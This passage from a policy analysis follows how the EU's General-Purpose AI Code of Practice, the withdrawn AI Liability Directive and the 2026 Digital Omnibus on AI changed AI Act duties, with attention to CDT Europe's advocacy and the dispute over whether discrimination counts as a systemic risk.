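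Later in March, two groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology. One consisted of lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven MEPs, all rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs for the law, objected that assessing and reducing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". (A shadow rapporteur follows a law for a political group other than the rapporteur's.)

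The lawmakers' objection carried political weight because they knew what Parliament had meant to achieve, but it is weaker evidence of what the Act means. Lawmakers cannot change a definition by explaining it afterwards, and the phrase "entirely voluntary" leaves out the remaining duty to assess foreseeable risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

The other letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, was signed by 16 organisations and individuals, including CDT Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights. They repeated much of CDT Europe's legal analysis and added a reply to the chairs, who had defended the draft partly by saying that many companies already used similar safety frameworks. The signatories said that only one of the company frameworks the chairs cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that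 Google's and Meta's omitted bias and discrimination. The criticism was fair, because existing company practice can show that a duty is workable but is a poor guide to which duties the law imposes.

The signatories also warned that external evaluators would examine only the risks the provider had identified, so a company that left out discrimination would face no outside check on it under the code.

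### The final code

The final code of 10 July 2025 requires every signatory to the safety and security chapter to assess four specified systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
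- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers.

Discrimination did not return as a separate item. The description of manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as ethnicity, but this would not cover the biased recruitment tool, because it does not manipulate anyone.

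However, the final code more clearly requires signatories to look for other risks. Under Measure 2.1, they must list their model's potentially systemic risks, working from five types that include risks to fundamental rights. They must draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and sexual abuse imagery. They then analyse each listed risk and decide whether it is systemic. Samwald and colleagues also expanded the possible sources of risk to include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

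Once a risk passes this stage, the signatory must develop scenarios for it, run evaluations, estimate its probability and severity, and set criteria for deciding whether it is acceptable. If it is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The same rules apply to discrimination as to cyberattacks once a signatory has identified it as systemic, but the signatory may use other criteria where measurable tiers don't suit the risk.

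The obstacle is the decision in between. The code still lists being "specific to high-impact capabilities" as an essential characteristic of systemic risk, which is the condition that CDT Europe opposed. The three versions compare as follows:

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that signatories must always assess | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Four, without discrimination | Four, without discrimination |
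| Discrimination | Always assessed | On a list for "potential consideration" | Considered when compiling the list of possible risks |
| Privacy | On a list of additional risks to consider | On a list for "potential consideration" | Considered when compiling the list of possible risks |
| Condition for adding other risks | Providers use several considerations, including high-impact capabilities | Must be specific to high-impact capabilities | Must be specific to high-impact capabilities, among other conditions |

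The developer of the model behind the recruitment tool has to consider discrimination but may stop there. It could argue that smaller models show the same prejudice, so the risk is not specific to advanced ones. That argument would be much less credible if the developer's own tests showed that the prejudice worsened as the model grew. CDT Europe won a better procedure for finding rights risks but lost on both the required list and the legal test. The result improves on the third draft, but it still depends a lot on how hard a developer looks for evidence that would create more work for it.

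### Signatories and enforcement

Most of the leading developers signed the code. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. Meta was the main exception. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Several of these companies give money to CDT in Washington, and CDT Europe's position on the code would have created more work for them.

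The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers since 2 August 2026. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explained that this date was for new models and that enforcement for existing ones would follow in 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported in November 2026 that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

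The code is voluntary, so any fine would be for breaking the AI Act, and the dispute over discrimination remains open. A signatory that decides biased scoring is not a systemic risk has followed the code's procedure, but the AI Office could still interpret Article 3(65) more broadly, and the EU's courts would make the final decision. The chairs wanted a narrower approach. In their July 2025 statement, they asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the systemic risk duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

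They also recommended regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging such revisions. On a two-year schedule, the first review would fall in mid-2027, a few months before the high-risk rules begin to apply to recruitment tools.

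## Simplification, delay and the Digital Omnibus

The rules for high-risk recruitment tools start in December 2027 instead of August 2026 because of the European Commission's "simplification" programme. The Commission wants to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms, according to Pillsbury's *Digital Omnibus* (2025). On 16 September 2025 it asked for evidence on how to simplify its laws on data, cybersecurity and AI. According to Inside Privacy's *Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025), it promised to lower costs for businesses while preserving high standards of fairness, security and privacy.

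In practice, "simplification" covers clearer procedures, later deadlines and weaker duties, which affect the people the AI Act protects very differently. Letting a welfare office reuse parts of its data protection assessment saves paperwork without weakening protection for claimants. Postponing the rights assessment leaves them without it for 16 months, and abolishing it would make that permanent. Supporters usually talk about duplicated paperwork and opponents about lost protections, so they are often discussing different parts of the law.

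### The withdrawn liability directive

Before the Commission amended the AI Act, it dropped a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in September 2022 to make it easier to claim compensation for harm from AI. According to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025), the directive's main tools were disclosure requirements and rebuttable presumptions. A court could have ordered a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system. If the claimant showed that the company had broken a relevant duty, the court could also have presumed that the breach had caused the harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

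On 11 February 2025 the Commission said it would probably withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement". US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the proposal was already in trouble. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025) noted that the technology industry had been pushing for simpler rules. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that the centre-right EPP, liberal Renew and far-right Patriots groups on Parliament's internal market committee sided with the Commission. The EPP stressed competitiveness and simplification.

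CDT Europe and five other organisations, including the consumer organisation BEUC (2025) and Mozilla, objected on 7 April in CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025). They argued that most people cannot prove that a company's fault caused the harm they suffered. One of their examples was a welfare claimant who would have to show that a risk assessment system wrongly cost them their benefits. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers AI systems, but it does not cover discrimination or allow claims against a deployer such as the welfare office. This was the letter's best point, because the AI Act may oblige the office to record a risk but gives the claimant no right to compensation if the harm happens.

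The signatories also presented liability rules as a form of simplification, because one EU regime would replace 27 national ones. That would help companies that sell across borders, although the withdrawn directive covered only certain aspects of liability claims and would have left much national law in place. They also wanted a stricter law than the one the Commission was withdrawing, with liability that does not depend on fault. Governments were unlikely to accept this, since they had been unable to agree on the milder directive.

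CDT Europe signed a letter against the directive's withdrawal. Three weeks later, it advertised the bulletin's April edition with the news that the directive "is out", without mentioning the letter. Whether the edition itself mentioned the letter is unknown.

### CDT Europe's case against reopening the AI Act

By the summer of 2025, some companies and lawmakers wanted to "stop the clock" on the AI Act. CDT Europe helped draft the main civil society reply, according to *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on civic freedoms. More than 50 organisations, experts and academics signed the letter of 9 July, which EDRi published as *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The signatories welcomed efforts to make the EU's digital laws clearer and more coherent, but objected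 to delaying the Act or renegotiating its content.

In the September letter about the timetable, CDT Europe and its co-signatories complained that governments were missing the deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Without these authorities, they wrote, it would be impossible to deal effectively with AI harms under the Act. EDRi published the letter as *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025), and epicenter.works as *Keep AI Act National Implementation On Track*. Parliament and the Council later cited the same missing authorities as a reason to postpone the rules.

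On 6 November, CDT Europe announced its response to the Commission's consultation, calling the Act the "cornerstone of Europe's human rights–based approach to AI" and saying that it "already strikes the right balance". This praise is surprising because CDT Europe had criticised the Act's risk-based approach in 2023 and then lost much of the argument over impact assessments. On 7 November, its staff ran a conference session on the Act's limited remedies for people harmed by AI. The most likely explanation for the praise is that CDT Europe expected to lose from a renegotiation, so it defended a compromise it only half liked.

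A week after that announcement, CDT Europe joined 126 other organisations in a more heated letter, EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025). The signatories called the expected changes an attempt to "covertly dismantle Europe's strongest protections against digital threats". "Covertly" was an exaggeration, since there had been a public call for evidence. But the Commission's proposal six days later showed that they were right to expect more than technical corrections.

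The bulletin covered the dispute that autumn. The September issue discussed simplification, and CDT Europe said the October issue would include "Civil society and industry's takes ahead of the Digital Omnibus" and an item on further simplification in the Commission's plans for 2026.

### The case for delay

The best argument for delay was that companies did not have the technical standards they needed. A company that follows one of the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, it must still comply, but it has to work out for itself how to test a system for accuracy or bias, and an authority may later disagree with its method. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) made this argument for the digital industry, and added that a delay would give Parliament and the Council time to assess properly whether the Act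 works. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from another technology trade association, also called for more realistic deadlines.

Smaller companies worried more about cost. The European AI Forum, a federation that speaks for AI start-ups, complained in *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) of duplicate assessments, overlapping transparency duties and inconsistent enforcement between countries. These are real problems, but most of them call for clearer procedures, and delay would not remove the duplication.

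The signatories of the July 2025 letter, which the 5Rights Foundation (2025) also published, said that industry was mainly responsible for the delay in standards because of its role in writing them. If that is true, it is a good reason to distrust the next request for more time, but it does not help a small firm that had no seat on the committees and still lacks a standard to follow.

Parliament and the Council accepted the case for delay. The recitals of their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, attribute higher costs than expected to delays in standards, guidance and setting up national authorities. This reasoning is convincing for providers' technical duties but less so for the fundamental rights impact assessment, for which a welfare office mainly needs a template and information from its supplier. The supplier's duty to provide that information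 was also postponed, so an earlier date for the assessment alone would have been awkward, though not impossible.

Some systems will escape the rules for longer than the new dates suggest. Existing systems used by public authorities must comply by 2030, but those in private use have no such deadline and can stay exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit is sold before the rules apply, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. This gives companies a clear incentive to sell early, and ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) predicts that they will rush non-compliant systems to market before December 2027.

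### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The Commission proposed the law on 19 November 2025. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March, according to Parliament's research service. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

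Besides the new dates, the main changes were these:

| Subject | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff knowledge of AI | Providers and deployers must ensure it | They must take measures to support it | Weaker duty |
| Systems that providers exempt from the high-risk category | Public registration | Public registration with less information | Weaker duty |
| Quality management | Simplified version for the smallest firms | Simplified version for all small and medium-sized firms | Lighter duty |
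| AI safety components in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Machinery law applies, with AI rules to follow | Different law |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Providers of high-risk systems may use it | Providers and deployers of AI systems generally may use it | Wider permission |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | No specific ban | Ban on certain systems and uses | New duty |

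Civil society had its clearest success on registration. The Commission had wanted to abolish public registration for systems that a provider exempts from the high-risk category. In February 2026, 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals opposed this in EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), saying that it would weaken enforcement for negligible savings. Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement. According to ECNL, however, the public entry no longer has to include the provider's justification or the countries where the system is available. Authorities can still request the full assessment, so those who lose access to information are mainly researchers, journalists and the people affected.

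A dispute over machinery almost stopped the deal. Parliament wanted to remove AI in all 12 regulated product sectors, including toys and medical devices, from the Act's direct scope. Caroli (2026) recounts in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz lobbied for the change. The final deal removed only machinery. The Commission must write comparable AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

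EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) warns that machinery law may miss harms to workers, such as monitoring and a faster pace of work. That worry is reasonable but partly misplaced, since the exemption concerns AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to. A system that monitors workers' performance, or allocates tasks by their behaviour, is listed separately as high-risk in Annex III and should remain under the Act.

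The wider permission to use sensitive data is more a conflict between two rights than a cut in protection. EDRi and ECNL fear that companies will come to treat health or ethnicity data as normal material for AI development, but Caroli reports that lawmakers across Parliament saw correcting bias as a public interest comparable to data protection. A welfare office cannot directly check whether its ranking delays payments to an ethnic minority without some data on ethnicity, and the original Act gave this permission only to the provider. The new law lets the office check for itself, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. With those limits, the change could help the people CDT Europe wants to protect.

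Parliament and the governments added a ban on "nudifier" tools to the Commission's proposal after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced sexual deepfakes in millions of cases, according to Caroli. The ban covers systems intended to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such material because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. It applies from December 2026. EDRi accepted that the harm was severe but objected to adding a political decision to a supposedly technical law, which is a fair criticism of the procedure.

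The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group. It gave the Office similar powers over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities can ask the Office to act, and it should tell them within four months whether it will.

Caroli called the outcome a "qualified success" and considered the Act's core requirements unchanged in substance. That judgment carries some weight because Caroli had co-written a critique of the code of practice with CDT Europe's Laura Lázaro Cabrera a year earlier. Some lawmakers who accepted the deal still disliked the method. "We cannot constantly reopen the legislative process," the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky told Euronews (2026).

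A second proposal from November 2025, often called the Data Omnibus, could matter more. It would narrow the definition of personal data, and it was still under negotiation when the AI deal was reached. ECNL points out that the AI Act borrows the term "profiling" from data protection law. If a provider could claim that its data was no longer personal, it could also claim that its system did not profile anyone. That would cast doubt on the benefit-ranking system's automatic high-risk status without any change to the AI Act.

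### Transparency guidance and the oversight bodies

Under the Omnibus, most transparency duties still apply from 2 August 2026. People must be able to find out that they are dealing with a chatbot, deployers must disclose deepfakes, and providers of generative AI must mark its output in a way that software can detect. Providers with systems already on the market got four more months, until 2 December, to meet the marking requirement.

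The Commission prepared the guidance late. It consulted on draft guidelines from 8 May to 3 June, according to CMS's *EU AI Act Developments* (2026). CENTR's *EU policy update June 2026* (2026) records that it presented a code of practice on AI-generated content in June, less than two months before companies' duties began. The code is voluntary and, like the one for general-purpose models, gives no presumption of compliance. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give either code general validity across the EU.

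In the June edition of the bulletin, Duprat-Macabies called the finished guidance and the new oversight bodies "major milestones". The bodies were a scientific panel of 60 experts and an Advisory Forum of 174 advisers, according to *Data and AI Governance & Ethics Briefing* (2026). Applications for the Forum had closed in September 2025, and civil society groups had complained about the wait in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. ECNL noted that the Commission prepared and negotiated the Omnibus while still without the advisory body that the Act provides for, and that it invited mainly companies to its "reality check" meetings.

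### Accounts of the May deal

The four organisations that reported the deal from a rights or privacy perspective described it very differently. EDRi called it deregulation "presented as simplification" and urged Parliament and the Council to reject it. ECNL also wrote of deregulation, but credited civil society with stopping the worst proposals. It welcomed the decision to keep the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some companies had wanted to abolish, and the option to cross-refer to data protection assessments, which ECNL had recommended.

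*Rewriting the rules of AI* (Fazlioglu, 2026) was written for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals who will have to apply the changes. It describes "relief" for mid-sized companies and a lighter "double burden" from overlapping product laws. ECNL saw the machinery change as letting industrial AI escape the Act, while the IAPP article presents it as reducing duplication. Both descriptions are accurate, but each gives only one side's reason to care about the change.

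The May edition of the bulletin was closer to IAPP in tone, at least in the three sentences that can be read. CDT Europe called May "a defining month for EU AI governance", reported an agreement "ahead of key AI Act obligations taking effect", and mentioned the draft guidance and debates about security, copyright and competition. In these sentences it did not judge the deal, use the words "simplification" or "deregulation", or say that the deal postponed the largest group of those obligations. A newcomer would need to know about the postponement, though the rest of the edition may explain it.

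These lines are therefore less slanted in tone than the 2023 editions, in which CDT Europe openly asked for changes to the law. It is harder to judge from lists of subjects whether its choice of news is slanted. Liability, privacy regulators and consumer protection appear often, as one would expect, but so do the Commission's industrial strategies, and industry's views on the Omnibus appear in October 2025.

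The stronger reason for caution is that CDT Europe took part in the events it was reporting. It signed the liability letter, helped draft the July letter and answered the Commission's consultation, and its deputy director now co-chairs the Advisory Forum whose appointment the bulletin welcomed. CDT Europe was not hiding its position, since it publicised its autumn letters and consultation response in separate posts. But it did not mention that position when announcing the April, September and October editions, so someone who read only those announcements could miss that the publisher was a party to the dispute.
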